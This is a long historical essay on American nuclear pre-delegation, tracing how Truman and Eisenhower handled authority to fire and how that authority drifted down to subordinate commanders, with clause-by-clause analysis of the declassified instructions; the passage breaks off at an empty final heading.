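# Nuclear pre-delegation since Eisenhower, and how authority to fire moves down to lower ranks and machines

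## What it means to authorize weapon use in advance

Nuclear pre-delegation is a political leader's advance permission for a military subordinate to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions without a new order. In the best-documented case, President Dwight Eisenhower authorized a small number of senior American commanders in the late 1950s to use nuclear weapons "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit a specific ..." by the president or someone empowered to act for him. Almost no documents about the arrangement were public before the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), and the text the government released three years later still had gaps.

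Since 1945, American presidents have kept release authority, the power to order the use of a nuclear weapon, for themselves. Eisenhower's sentence addresses the risk that a Soviet attack might come too fast for anyone to ask the president, or might kill him or cut off communication with him, leaving American forces intact but without an order to fire. In their *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, written for the head of the Strategic Air Command (the Air Force's long-range bomber force), the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the officers who held this advance permission "Authorizing Commanders". They described the permission as an emergency measure, valid only until someone could reach the president again.

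Authorizing weapon use in advance is a much older practice than nuclear pre-delegation. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, point out that for centuries naval captains sailed with orders for situations they would meet out of reach of their governments. Conventional forces still do this when senior officers delegate the approval of attacks to lower ranks, and when engineers build weapons that fire according to rules written months earlier. Because a mistake with nuclear weapons could do far more harm, officials had to write down what authority they were handing over and on what terms.

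### Succession, devolution and custody

Presidential succession transfers the whole office of president. Under the Constitution and the Presidential Succession Act of 1947, the office goes to the vice president, then the Speaker of the House, then the president pro tempore of the Senate, then the cabinet officers in the order their departments were created. Feaver and Geers doubt that succession could work fast enough in a nuclear attack. One strike might kill most of the people in the line of succession, and few survivors would know the war plans.

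Devolution of military command is narrower because it transfers only the role of commander in chief, first to the secretary of defense, then to the next-highest-ranking military officer, and so on down. Its legal basis is weak, and it can lead to what Feaver and Geers call the problem of "multiple presidents," in which a communications link to a senior official fails, comes back and fails again, leaving two people each with reason to think they are in command.

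Under pre-delegation, the president remains in command. He gives a subordinate conditional permission to fire, sets its limits, and can take control back when communications return. For this reason, *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a primer on the nuclear command website The President and the Bomb, treats pre-delegation as compatible with sole presidential authority. A commander who fires under the permission draws his authority from the president, and any use that doesn't trace back to the president is unauthorized. In practice, though, the officer on the spot decides whether the condition has been met, and the legal source of his authority does little to check his judgment.

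Custody means physical possession of the weapon, which is separate from permission to use it. A squadron can have a bomb in its bunker without being allowed to use it. A commander can also have permission to use a bomb stored in someone else's warehouse, but can't act on that permission until the bomb arrives.

### The always/never dilemma

In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, his statement to a Senate committee, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) calls the central difficulty the always/never dilemma. For deterrence, nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, even after a devastating first strike, but for safety they must never go off by accident or without authority. Steps toward one goal tend to undermine the other. Feaver gives the example of pre-delegation. Spreading authority and capability to lower echelons can spoil an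 enemy's plan for a first strike, but it also raises the chance that someone confused in battle uses a weapon wrongly.

In the chapter with Geers, he adds a third demand, civilian control to a degree far beyond what conventional weapons require. This demand can go unmet even when "never" is satisfied. If a general fires exactly as his instructions allow, the use is authorized, but no elected official decided to fire at that moment.

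Pre-delegation inherently carries a risk of unauthorized use. A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until someone enters the code. If only the president has the code, a commander who can't reach the president can't use the weapon, which defeats the purpose of authorizing him in advance. So the commander must already have everything he needs to give a valid launch order. Feaver and Geers conclude that such a commander could also make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone below him, so the arrangement depends on his integrity. They consider the risk tolerable as long as commanders keep to the terms of their authorization, but still "not inconsequential."

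Holding authority tightly at the top also has risks. Feaver told the senators of a "paradox of control" in which tightening restrictions until subordinates can't do their jobs gives them more reason to invent work-arounds that their superiors don't know about or don't fully understand.

### Too little time, or no means of asking

The phrase "urgency of time and circumstances" combines two reasons for delegating. The president may be on the telephone, but the attack will land before he can hear the facts and answer. Or there may be hours to spare, but nobody can find him. A February 1957 draft, which appears in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, had separate clauses for a commander who "is unable to obtain a decision" and for one who judges that there is no time to obtain it.

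The difference affects what a commander must do before firing. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to President Lyndon Johnson, explained how in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964). Commanders could fire defensive nuclear weapons against an incoming air or missile attack without calling the president if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack. Before retaliating for a nuclear strike on the United States, they had to make every effort to reach him.

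Better telephones, buried cables and airborne command posts help a commander who can't get through, but they do almost nothing for one who has only four minutes. Permission that depends on a broken link lapses when the link is restored, whereas permission given because time is short stays in force for as long as the other side's weapons remain fast.

How fast is a matter of subtraction:

time to decide = time from launch to impact − (detection + assessment + transmission)

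An intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to reach its target, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by US senators Hart and Goldwater. In the early 1960s, the first missile-warning radars, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, gave at least 15 minutes' warning, according to the Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*. Up to half the flight could therefore be over before anyone in North America knew of it. If assessment then took five minutes and sending the order took two (round numbers for illustration), the president had eight minutes to decide. Satellites that could detect a missile's exhaust shortly after launch came into service in the early 1970s and restored most of the time lost to late detection. Missiles launched from submarines close to the coast could eliminate that gain because their flight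 was shorter.

A bomber raid in the late 1950s would have left the president far more time to decide. The Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radars along the northern edge of the continent, was nearly complete by 1960. A bomber detected there, at roughly 69 degrees north, still had about 1,650 miles to fly to Minneapolis. At 500 miles an hour, that would take more than three hours, so the president would still have had two hours after an hour of assessment.

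Those hours were available for the decision to retaliate, but not to an air-defence crew, whose nuclear-tipped rocket could hit a bomber only while it was in range. Feaver and Geers note that defensive weapons are useful only for a very short time. They find the case for pre-delegating them much stronger, partly because the warheads would go off mainly over the United States and Canada instead of enemy soil. Eisenhower's first grants followed the same logic. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, reports that they were made in the mid-1950s for the air defence of US territory.

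Officials should be slow to cut assessment from the terms of an advance authorization, however tempting that is, and the senators' report shows why. On 3 June 1980 a faulty circuit in a communications device put random 2s in place of zeros in messages to the command posts, and screens at Strategic Air Command showed incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes officers at all the command posts concluded that the data were false, because the satellites and radars had reported no launch and the posts' screens showed different attacks. In 1979 duty officers held 78 conferences over detections that might have meant a threat to North America. None of these alarms reached the last stage of the procedure, the conference that brings in the president.

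Forces also need time to act on an order. During the 1950s, the Strategic Air Command put a growing share of its bombers on 15-minute alert, according to *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, an official history by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975). If bombers need 15 minutes to prepare and warning comes only 15 minutes before an attack, no time is left for deliberation. The Air Force reduced this problem by separating the decision to take off from the decision to attack, so that crews could take off on warning alone and wait in the air for the order to attack.

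### How authority moves down

A president who signs a pre-delegation order has moved authority on purpose. It can also sink further than he meant. Downward drift is movement of the effective decision to fire below the level that its original holder intended, and several different mechanisms produce it:

- **Formal grant.** The holder signs a document that names the officers and the conditions. Eisenhower's instructions are the model. A grant is not drift in itself, but it puts authority where drift can begin.
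- **Sub-delegation.** The officer who received the authority passes it on to his own subordinates. Eisenhower saw this coming. At a meeting in June 1958 he said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and yet, as Burr notes, he accepted that the need for speed might require more delegation.
- **A loosely read condition.** The words stay the same and the reader stretches them. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, then head of the Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing planes for an attack he would destroy them before they left the ground. Feaver and Geers report that he believed he had gained the authority to act in practice. Massing planes are not an attack, and an officer who treats them as one has moved the decision for war to himself.
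- **Possession of an unlocked weapon.** Where no lock or missing part stands in the way, whoever holds the weapon can fire it, whatever the paperwork allows. Authority stays put in this case and ability moves, which in a crisis may come to the same thing.
- **A rule built into a machine or a plan.** Someone decides beforehand what will trigger the weapon, and nobody decides again. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted atomic operations "pre-planned for automatic execution to the maximum extent possible", with little reliance on messages once war had begun. He meant plans that aircrews would carry out. Feaver told the Senate that engineers had for decades been able to remove people from the launch sequence altogether, and that every generation of strategic leaders had thought it foolhardy.

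For conventional weapons, the power to approve an attack on a particular target is called engagement authority. Rules of engagement are the standing orders on when and how units may use force. Commanders routinely delegate engagement authority. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general whom Feaver and Geers quote, advised in 2014 that it be given to "the lowest possible level", to people close enough to observe what is going on.

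Two more terms describe a person's role when a machine does part of the work. With a human in the loop, the system finds a target and waits for a person to approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when a ship's gun fires automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor sits by the cut-off switch. The subtraction above applies to the sailor too. If the gun fires three seconds after it detects something, and he needs five to understand what it has detected, he is nominally on the loop but can't judge whether to stop the gun before it fires.

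### The starting point under Truman

Presidential control of the bomb began after its first use. Secretary of War Henry Stimson approved the strike order against Japan on 25 July 1945, and President Harry Truman never gave it formal written approval. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, reported that another bomb could be ready in about a week. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, replied that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President." The President and the Bomb treats this order as the more persuasive origin of presidential control.

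For the next several years, the president controlled the use of nuclear weapons mainly through civilian custody. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission made and kept the bombs, and the armed forces could get them only if the president directed a transfer. The services disliked this arrangement. During the Berlin crisis of 1948, Defense Secretary James Forrestal argued that divided responsibility would cause confusion and delay if the Soviet Union attacked in force, and that crews ought to know the weapon they were to deliver. Wainstein and colleagues recount that on 15 July Truman told him he would keep the decision in his own hands and not leave it to "some dashing lieutenant-colonel". Six days later Truman heard both sides together. Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, cites the diary of David Lilienthal,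 the commission's chairman, which records Truman saying at that meeting that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it wipes out women and children and unarmed people. Truman decided that week to leave custody with the commission.

Truman's motives were probably mixed. According to Forrestal's diary, which Wainstein and colleagues cite, Truman told him privately that the decision was connected to the coming election and that they could revisit it afterwards. But in April 1949, after winning the election, Truman told the commission's scientific advisers that the matter would stay settled for as long as he had any say in it.

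In May 1948 Army Secretary Kenneth Royall asked who would order the use of nuclear weapons, a question that the decision on custody had left open. He thought the Joint Chiefs might act on their own initiative, and he wanted the point settled to prevent delay after a sudden attack. The National Security Council replied in September with NSC-30. The paper left the decision to the president, to take "when he considers such decision to be required", and advised against deciding beforehand when and in what circumstances to use the weapons. Nobody could foresee how a war would begin, it argued, so "a prescription preceding diagnosis could invite disaster." Pre-delegation is a prescription of that kind. But NSC-30 made no provision for a sudden attack that killed the president. By 1950 LeMay was arguing that senior officers must be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington.

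Truman gave the military custody of few weapons. From 1951 it held at most nine complete weapons, on Guam, out of a stockpile that reached 720 bombs in his last year in office. In September 1952 he approved a paper under which the Defense Department would take custody of weapons overseas and of as many at home as readiness required, while he kept the authority to use them. The transfers became large under Eisenhower, as new designs sealed the nuclear core inside the weapon and planners came to expect a war with little warning. By January 1961 the military had physical custody of 90 percent of a stockpile of more than 18,000 weapons.

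## Eisenhower's standing authorizations, 1956-1960

Eisenhower first moved away from Truman's policy in March 1956, as the National Security Council was finishing NSC 5602/1, the administration's statement of basic security policy. Its eleventh paragraph made it policy to integrate nuclear weapons "with other weapons in the arsenal of the United States" and left their use to the president. On 15 March, Eisenhower approved the paragraph with a new final sentence: "Such authorization as may be given in advance will be determined by the President." The President and the Bomb connects the addition with a memorandum on presidential authorization that the Joint Chiefs had sent to the secretary of defense a month earlier.

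In 1948 NSC-30 had advised against deciding beforehand when to use the bomb. The new sentence made advance permission a normal part of policy and left the president to choose who would get it, though it didn't itself authorize anyone to fire. Under paragraph 13, the United States would consult allies before a nuclear decision only if there was time and nobody had attacked American territory or forces. Pre-delegation was meant for situations that didn't meet those conditions, so allies could expect no consultation when a commander acted under it.

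### Why air defence came first

Five weeks later, on 18 April 1956, Eisenhower approved the "Authorization for the Expenditure of Atomic Weapons in Air Defense". ("Expenditure" was the military's word for use.) James Lay, the council's executive secretary, summarized its terms in his *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* of September 1958. Commanders could use nuclear weapons against an air attack over the United States, its territories and possessions, and the coastal air defence identification zones, where arriving aircraft had to identify themselves. Censors have removed another item from Lay's list.

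Eisenhower had asked James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study how technology could protect the country from surprise attack. In February 1955, Killian's panel of 42 outside experts, mostly civilian scientists and engineers, reported that nuclear warheads should become "the major armament" of air defence and that the military should have "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads." The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), which draws on a book by the historian Christopher Bright, explains why. Bombers flew high and fast, and the anti-aircraft weapons of the time often missed. A nuclear warhead could destroy a bomber and the bomb on board without coming close to hitting it. The defenders had to engage the bombers as far from their targets as possible, which left too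 little time to ask the president.

The panel also expected these warheads to do little harm on the ground, because they were small and would explode at high altitude. Firing all of them would release about as much explosive power as a single strategic weapon, and the added radioactivity would be "of no consequence at all." In July 1957 an Air Force interceptor over Nevada fired a Genie, a nuclear air-to-air rocket, which exploded 18,000 feet above five officers who had volunteered to stand underneath.

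These estimates covered blast and fallout. They didn't cover a crew that mistook an airliner or an American bomber for a Soviet one.

Air-defence units also came to have few non-nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the air defence of Florida non-nuclear. An officer in their war room asked how many conventional warheads the Army's Nike-Hercules missile sites across the country held, and was told there were two at each of 34 sites. A force armed this way cannot do its job without permission to use nuclear weapons. By 1961 air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal.

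Officials discussed the air defense authorization in public. In September 1957 General Earle Partridge, head of the Continental Air Defense Command, told *U.S. News and World Report* that the president had approved the use of any weapon "without reference to anybody" if there was a hostile aircraft in the system. He added that his people would probably be "on the phone talking to people when the thing went off." By his account, a single hostile aircraft was enough, a lower threshold than Eisenhower ever accepted for the other authorizations. The interview drew little attention until the *New York Times* cited it 13 months later, after which the Pentagon wrote stricter rules against public comment.

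### A wider permission on paper, 1957

State and Defense officials spent the first months of 1957 drafting a much broader authorization. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* (Wellerstein, 2020) describes the circumstances in a version of 6 February as very broad, since a hostile attack almost anywhere would have met them. The draft ruled out using nuclear weapons against a minor attack or to defend minor American forces. It also limited the size and number of weapons to what the military targets required, and the commander had to report their use immediately. Whether there was time to ask the president depended on "the judgment of the operational commander". The sentence that commanders eventually received omits those words and requires that time and circumstances "clearly" rule out a presidential decision, but the same officer still had to judge whether they did.

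Secretary of State John Foster Dulles met Defense Secretary Charles Wilson and Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to discuss the proposal on 19 April, according to the National Security Archive's list of the drafting papers. On 15 May two of Dulles's advisers, Smith and Bowie (1957), recommended in *Use of Nuclear Weapons* that he accept the proposal's most consequential part, pre-delegation to the head of the Strategic Air Command in case a nuclear attack prevented communication with the president.

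Eisenhower approved the new authorization on 22 May 1957. It repeated the air-defence permission and added these, according to Lay:

- defence against attack by sea, in American territory and the international waters next to it;
- defence of American forces in foreign territory and international waters against forces of the "Sino-Soviet Bloc", meaning the Soviet Union, China and their allies;
- retaliation after a nuclear attack on the continental United States.

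None of the additions took effect that day. The Defense Department first had to write "Implementing Instructions", which needed the State Department's concurrence and Eisenhower's approval. In 1957 Eisenhower approved only the terms on which he would give commanders authority to retaliate, although the Los Angeles Times, in *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, reported when the first documents came out in 1998 that he had given them the authority that year. On the evidence released so far, the permission for air defence remained the only standing one in force until at least early 1959.

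### The drafting disputes, 1958-1959

State and Defense brought two disagreements to Eisenhower on 27 June 1958. On the first, Dulles thought the president gained a great political advantage by keeping control of nuclear weapons himself, but he didn't press the point. The second was whether a commander defending American forces abroad must respect agreements with the host country.

Dulles also expected the instructions to leak. He feared that allied governments would then try to restrict nuclear use or even expel American forces, according to Burr's account of notes by General Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's staff secretary. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven top commanders would read the instructions, and that each would certify that he had shown them to nobody else. This made a leak less likely, but it also meant that a host government might first learn of the permission when an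 American general used it on its territory.

Eisenhower settled the dispute over host countries by ordering a new draft that barred commanders from violating existing or future agreements. He also told the State Department to review those agreements and try to change any that made it harder for American forces to defend themselves. There would be three copies of the general instructions. Each commander would then get his own sealed version, with guidance on the agreements that applied to him.

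The new draft arrived in August, and Lay reviewed it for Gordon Gray, Eisenhower's special assistant for national security affairs. On 10 September Gray took it to the president at Newport, Rhode Island, and they discussed it for about an hour and a half. Gray's *Memorandum for Record of Meeting Between Eisenhower and Gray* shows how Lay's questions were handled.

Lay's sharpest question was about one of the draft's examples of an attack, a single submarine trying to enter a major American harbour submerged. The draft defined an attack as "a major hostile assault" large enough to be "an immediate and vital military threat" to the United States or to major American forces. Lay noted drily that one submarine was presumably evidence enough of hostile intent to fit the definition. Eisenhower emphatically rejected the example. He said the Navy had other ways to deal with a submarine once it had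 found one, and he compared the intrusion to American planes flying over the Caspian Sea. He seems to have meant that the United States made similar intrusions itself and did not regard them as acts of war.

Lay also objected to a paragraph that let a commander defend his forces by striking all elements of the attacking force, including those inside Soviet bloc territory. With long-range weapons, he wrote, this might amount to retaliation. If a bomber attacked an American fleet, for instance, its home airfield and the headquarters that sent it could count as elements of the attacking force. Eisenhower had the same objection to a paragraph he called too broad, general and unqualified. He did not want to authorize a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union in reply to an attack on American forces that neither involved nor threatened the continental United States.

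Eisenhower left other questions about the draft unresolved. It allowed a commander to assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Soviet bloc. Lay asked whether it might instead belong to a Middle Eastern country, since there could be fighting in that region. Gray recorded no answer. Lay also wondered whether the phrase "within effective enemy striking range" meant anything in an age of long-range missiles. Eisenhower agreed that the paragraph wasn't entirely clear but left it unchanged.

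The section on retaliation also worried Eisenhower because it had no procedure for commanders to confirm that a nuclear attack on the United States had really happened. He recalled Orson Welles's 1938 radio play, in which fake news bulletins about a Martian invasion had frightened some listeners, and talked at some length about nuclear strikes launched on false information. He wanted the text to make very clear that the commander "in fact knew" of the attack, and he refused to accept the section without a means of authentication.

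Among other changes, Eisenhower added "clearly" to the draft's clause about urgency of time and circumstances. Where the draft extended authority to the commanders of "numbered forces", he added "as specifically approved by the President", so that the Defense Department could not choose those commanders on its own.

Officials brought a revised version to the White House on 19 December. The president's son and aide, John Eisenhower, took the notes, which appear in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. The group first discussed a plan to disperse more nuclear weapons to overseas bases. The president said he felt there was an increasing lack of control over them. General Twining answered that dispersal did reduce control, but that weapons stored elsewhere might not reach a commander in time. Eisenhower approved the plan. He had few reservations about anti-aircraft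 and anti-submarine weapons, but he wanted a careful review of how the military would protect the large weapons.

Eisenhower asked whether the instructions applied only if the enemy used nuclear weapons. Gray said that they applied to any attack, nuclear or not, that threatened to destroy American forces overseas. Eisenhower's question is odd because the authorization he had approved 19 months earlier already covered the defence of those forces and, according to Lay's summary, did not require the enemy to have used nuclear weapons first.

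Eisenhower then wondered whether, if a submarine fired two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, the commander would suddenly decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force. He brought up the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937. Japan apologized and paid compensation, and the two countries did not go to war over it. He didn't want such an incident to grow into a major battle. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, assured him that the paper set out only principles and that each commander's own instructions would deal with such cases. Eisenhower let the matter pass but kept the paper to study further.

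According to William Burr's 1998 commentary for the National Security Archive, Eisenhower was especially concerned that nobody pass the authority to lower commanders, such as the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval.

By early 1959 Eisenhower had approved the general instructions, subject to revision, and he kept revising them until May 1960. On 2 November 1959 he wrote to Thomas Gates, who had succeeded Quarles, about the danger of "giving license" to the Pentagon and the commanders. As Burr recounts, he asked Gates to meet the commanders in person and make sure they were of "one mind" about the "letter and spirit" of the instructions. He also wanted to approve the wording of any further guidance himself. The individual instructions for the Strategic Air, Atlantic and European commands date from about December.

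### The instructions clause by clause

The commanders worked under different rules in different situations. The table's air defence entries come from Lay's summary. The rest come from Burr's 1998 commentary, which relies partly on Bundy's 1964 summary, for Johnson, of essentially the same rules.

| Situation | Contact with the president | What the commander could attack |
|---|---|---|
| Air attack on the United States | Not required | Aircraft over the United States and its coastal zones |
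| Major attack on American forces abroad or at sea | Every effort, unless he had to act at once to avert a catastrophic defeat | The hostile forces, but not Soviet territory |
| Nuclear attack on the United States | Every effort; he could act only if contact was impossible | The enemy responsible, including its own territory |

**Who held the authority.** The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Strategic Air Command that the president had authorized "certain Commanders of Unified and Specified Commands". A unified command combined forces from several services, usually in one region, while a specified command, such as the Strategic Air Command, came mainly from one service. The 1957 authorization allowed these commanders to pass the authority down where necessary, but no lower than the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces. These were large formations such as the Sixth Fleet,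 which covered the Mediterranean. The 1958 draft added joint task forces of equal standing.

The authority to retaliate moved down in steps. The president gave the order if anyone could reach him. If nobody could, the secretary of defense could give it, according to the National Security Archive (2001). A commander could order retaliation on his own authority only if he could not reach even the Joint Chiefs.

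The final text replaced one example of an attack, a submarine entering a harbour, with a submarine launching missiles at the United States. Its other examples included missile, bomber or strafing attacks on a "major U.S. force" and a major assault on an area that such a force occupied. Attacks on forces at sea or abroad had to show "the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective". A commander can observe the size of an attack, at least roughly, but to judge its intention he has to guess what the enemy will do next.

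According to Burr, a commander had to try to reach the president only as far as was "consistent with the preservation of his command". The commander himself decided when another attempt to call would put his forces at risk.

The Atlantic commander's version went further. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, shows that he had to list every possible means of communication in advance and be ready to use them all. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only after establishing that communication was impossible. The section on retaliation apparently refers back to this procedure for authentication. If so, Eisenhower got only part of what he had asked for at Newport. He had wanted the commander to know that an attack had happened, but this wording let the commander infer it from silence, which a technical failure might also produce.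 The deleted passages nearby may contain further checks.

**Limits on targets.** The three commanders' versions share a paragraph that restricts nuclear use to "circumstances of grave necessity". At the December meeting, Quarles said a commander defending his forces could pursue the attackers as necessary into any territory except the Soviet Union, which he could enter only if the United States had been attacked. The exception did not cover China, where Eisenhower thought American forces might hit bases that threatened them but should not go so far as to strike Chungking with big weapons. Gray said retaliation would be only enough to remove the local threat.

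**Allied consent.** An earlier draft had made some uses "subject to the consent" of the country whose territory was involved. The final wording was "subject to applicable agreements or understandings, if any", so a commander needed a country's consent only if an agreement required it. Lay noticed the change, and Eisenhower had no difficulty with it. The same wording appears in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe*. It mattered most in Europe because the commander's forces there were stationed in allied countries.

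The permission ended once the commander could reach the president or someone acting for him, so a president who regained contact could stop any further use. Ballistic missiles already in flight could not be recalled, but manned aircraft could, and the Atlantic commander had to warn his aircrews that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

### Two torpedoes and a carrier

If the carrier in Eisenhower's example were in the Norwegian Sea, under the Atlantic Command, when two torpedoes hit it, its captain would have no authority to use nuclear weapons. The Atlantic commander would have that authority, and a fleet commander under him would have it only if the president had specifically approved it.

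The Atlantic commander must first decide whether this is an attack in the defined sense, and the definition doesn't settle the question. The torpedoes were clearly meant to disable the ship, but one carrier might be a "major U.S. force" or only part of one, as the *Panay* was. According to a 1960 memorandum by Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, which Burr published, the carriers of the Second Fleet, in the Atlantic, had 167 nuclear targets in the war plan. This supports calling the carrier major, because losing it would weaken the force meant to strike the Soviet Union. On the other hand, a lone submarine captain may have acted without orders.

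He then has to know whose submarine it was. He could treat an unidentified attacker as Soviet if the final text kept the assumption that Lay questioned.

Then he must decide from sonar reports, while a ship burns, whether there is time to ask Washington. The torpedoes have already struck, so the urgency comes from what the submarine might do next. If it is lining up on a second ship, a call could take too long. If it has fled, he has time to call and no reason under the clause to act alone.

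If the commander does act, the submarine itself is the easiest target to justify. Eisenhower asked Gray at Newport why the Navy could not destroy a submarine without nuclear weapons, but on reflection he thought nuclear depth charges might be appropriate. The commander can't strike the submarine's base if it is in the Soviet Union, because nobody has attacked the United States. If the base is in another Soviet bloc country, the rule that Quarles described allows pursuit "as necessary", and the commander again decides what is necessary.

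In the worst version of the example, a radio link has failed, and the Atlantic commander tries every means of reaching Washington but gets no answer. Under the released wording of his instructions, he may then assume that someone has attacked the United States. The ban on striking the Soviet Union no longer holds, and the section on retaliation may apply. He could go from two torpedoes to a possible strike on Soviet territory without breaking any rule in the released text.

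Quarles gave his assurance in December 1958 that each commander's own instructions would deal with cases like this. It is impossible to tell whether they did, because the pages where such rules would appear are still secret.

### A nuclear reply to a conventional attack

The torpedoes in Eisenhower's example were conventional. Burr points out that the instructions generally did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces overseas. If the Soviet Union and its allies had suddenly invaded West Germany and overwhelmed American forces there with tanks and artillery, the U.S. commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

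The instructions allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack because their test was whether the enemy was about to destroy a major force, and tanks could destroy an army as surely as an atomic bomb could. This also matched existing policy. NSC 5602/1 had already made nuclear weapons part of the general arsenal, and NATO planned to use them early in a major battle in central Europe, where it did not expect to hold with conventional forces alone. Authority to use them only after the enemy did would not have helped in that battle.

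According to Burr, Eisenhower had reservations about this but thought it fitted his idea of deterrence. He believed Soviet leaders would not make a decision that would lead to their own destruction, so they would not start such a war if they expected it to go nuclear. But a general might then have to decide whether a conventional battle had become desperate enough to start a nuclear war. Retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States at least follows an event that somebody can confirm. A commander whose front is collapsing has to predict how the battle will end, at a time when he has good reason to fear the worst.

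### What is still classified

The 23-page general instructions have gaps. According to Burr, the Defense Department's representative on the panel that released them in 2001 apparently objected that some passages related to war plans then in effect. The released text also leaves out who belonged to the "restricted group of people" allowed to know about the arrangement.

The commanders' versions have larger gaps. In the copies the State Department published, censors removed three full pages from the Strategic Air Command's instructions, four from the European Command's and six from the Atlantic Command's. One sentence in the Atlantic version reads "you may not expend nuclear weapons for", and the rest is blank. The Eisenhower Library's copies are also incomplete, and a line drawn across each page suggests that later versions replaced them.

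The subject of paragraph 6g of the 1958 draft is still secret, as is what became of it. Eisenhower told Gray that he did not understand the paragraph. He expressed great concern about security and said he would not be inclined to approve the paragraph without convincing evidence that it was needed.

### Why civilians accepted the risk

The political scientist Peter Roman published the basic study of these decisions, "Ike's Hair Trigger", in 1998, just before that year's releases. He asked why civilian leaders "willingly reduced their control" in such a critical area and accepted the added danger. Three years later, Burr had read the instructions and still found the question challenging.

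Burr's own answer is that Eisenhower believed Soviet leaders would never choose their own destruction, so commanders would probably never need to use their permission, and its risks were tolerable. This has a weakness as an argument for deterrence, because the Soviet Union could not be deterred by an arrangement it didn't know about, and outside air defence Eisenhower kept the details from nearly everyone. At most, Soviet planners might have guessed that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. The argument also does not address the danger of an accident or a false report, which Eisenhower had worried about at Newport.

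Burr adds that Eisenhower had great confidence in his commanders' discipline. Eisenhower had been a senior officer himself and knew such officers far better than most presidents do. But LeMay said he was ready to strike Soviet planes before they took off, which shows that not all the commanders deserved this confidence equally. Authority also later reached officers below the ranks Eisenhower had named.

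In his 1998 commentary, Burr suggests that presidents issued the instructions partly to reduce the danger of a catastrophic nuclear exchange. Without written limits, a commander in Germany who had lost contact with Washington might have treated a local attack as the start of a general war. Under the instructions, he could defend his army but could not automatically strike the Soviet Union. Eisenhower's edits support this reading, since nearly all of them narrowed what a commander could do. Still, Burr sees reasons to doubt that these limits would have prevented a wider war. The first national nuclear war plan, completed in 1960, called for massive nuclear use in the opening attack, and nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have kept a nuclear war inside Europe.

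The drafting record suggests that Eisenhower feared being unable to answer an attack more than he feared a commander misusing the authority, and that he tried to reduce the risk of misuse through careful wording, personal briefings and strict secrecy. None of these measures could physically stop an officer who misread the situation from firing.

On 19 January 1961, the day before John F. Kennedy took office, Goodpaster showed him the book of advance authorizations in the president's emergency satchel. He explained that the authorizations were meant to ensure that the United States "could not be caught by surprise."

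## How authority reached lower ranks than the instructions named, 1959-1962

Eisenhower's written instructions let authority to use nuclear weapons pass no lower than the commanders of numbered fleets, armies and air forces, and only with his specific approval. In January 1961, Daniel Ellsberg told McGeorge Bundy that in the Pacific it had passed much lower. Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers ten years later, was then a 29-year-old analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded mainly by the Air Force.

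### What Ellsberg heard in the Pacific

In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, Ellsberg (2009) traces the claim to a Navy-sponsored study of how Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in chief in the Pacific, controlled his nuclear weapons. Ellsberg joined the study group in the autumn of 1959. Felt let the group "talk to anyone, see anything," and in 1959 and 1960 they visited every command post in the region, including those on Guam and Taiwan and the Seventh Fleet's command ship.

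Ellsberg says he learned that Eisenhower had authorized theater commanders to act if they lost contact with Washington, and that Felt had "likewise delegated that authority downward in his command, under like conditions." In 2017 he described a longer chain, from Felt to the Seventh Fleet, then to various commanders, and then to people below them. If he is right, sub-delegation below the commander of the Seventh Fleet broke Eisenhower's rules.

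The condition was also easy to meet. According to Ellsberg, the links from Hawaii to Washington and to the western Pacific each failed about once a day. Suppose that in a crisis the chance of a Soviet attack is one in a hundred each day, and that an attack would certainly cut an officer's link. In a hundred such days the officer would see about 101 outages, only one of them caused by an attack, so an officer who took an outage as a sign of attack would nearly always be wrong.

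That arithmetic overstates the chance of error by an officer who tries his other channels before drawing a conclusion, as the Atlantic commander's instructions required, because all the channels would fail together much less often than any one of them. Ellsberg doesn't say how long the outages lasted or whether other routes stayed open.

### What the documents confirm

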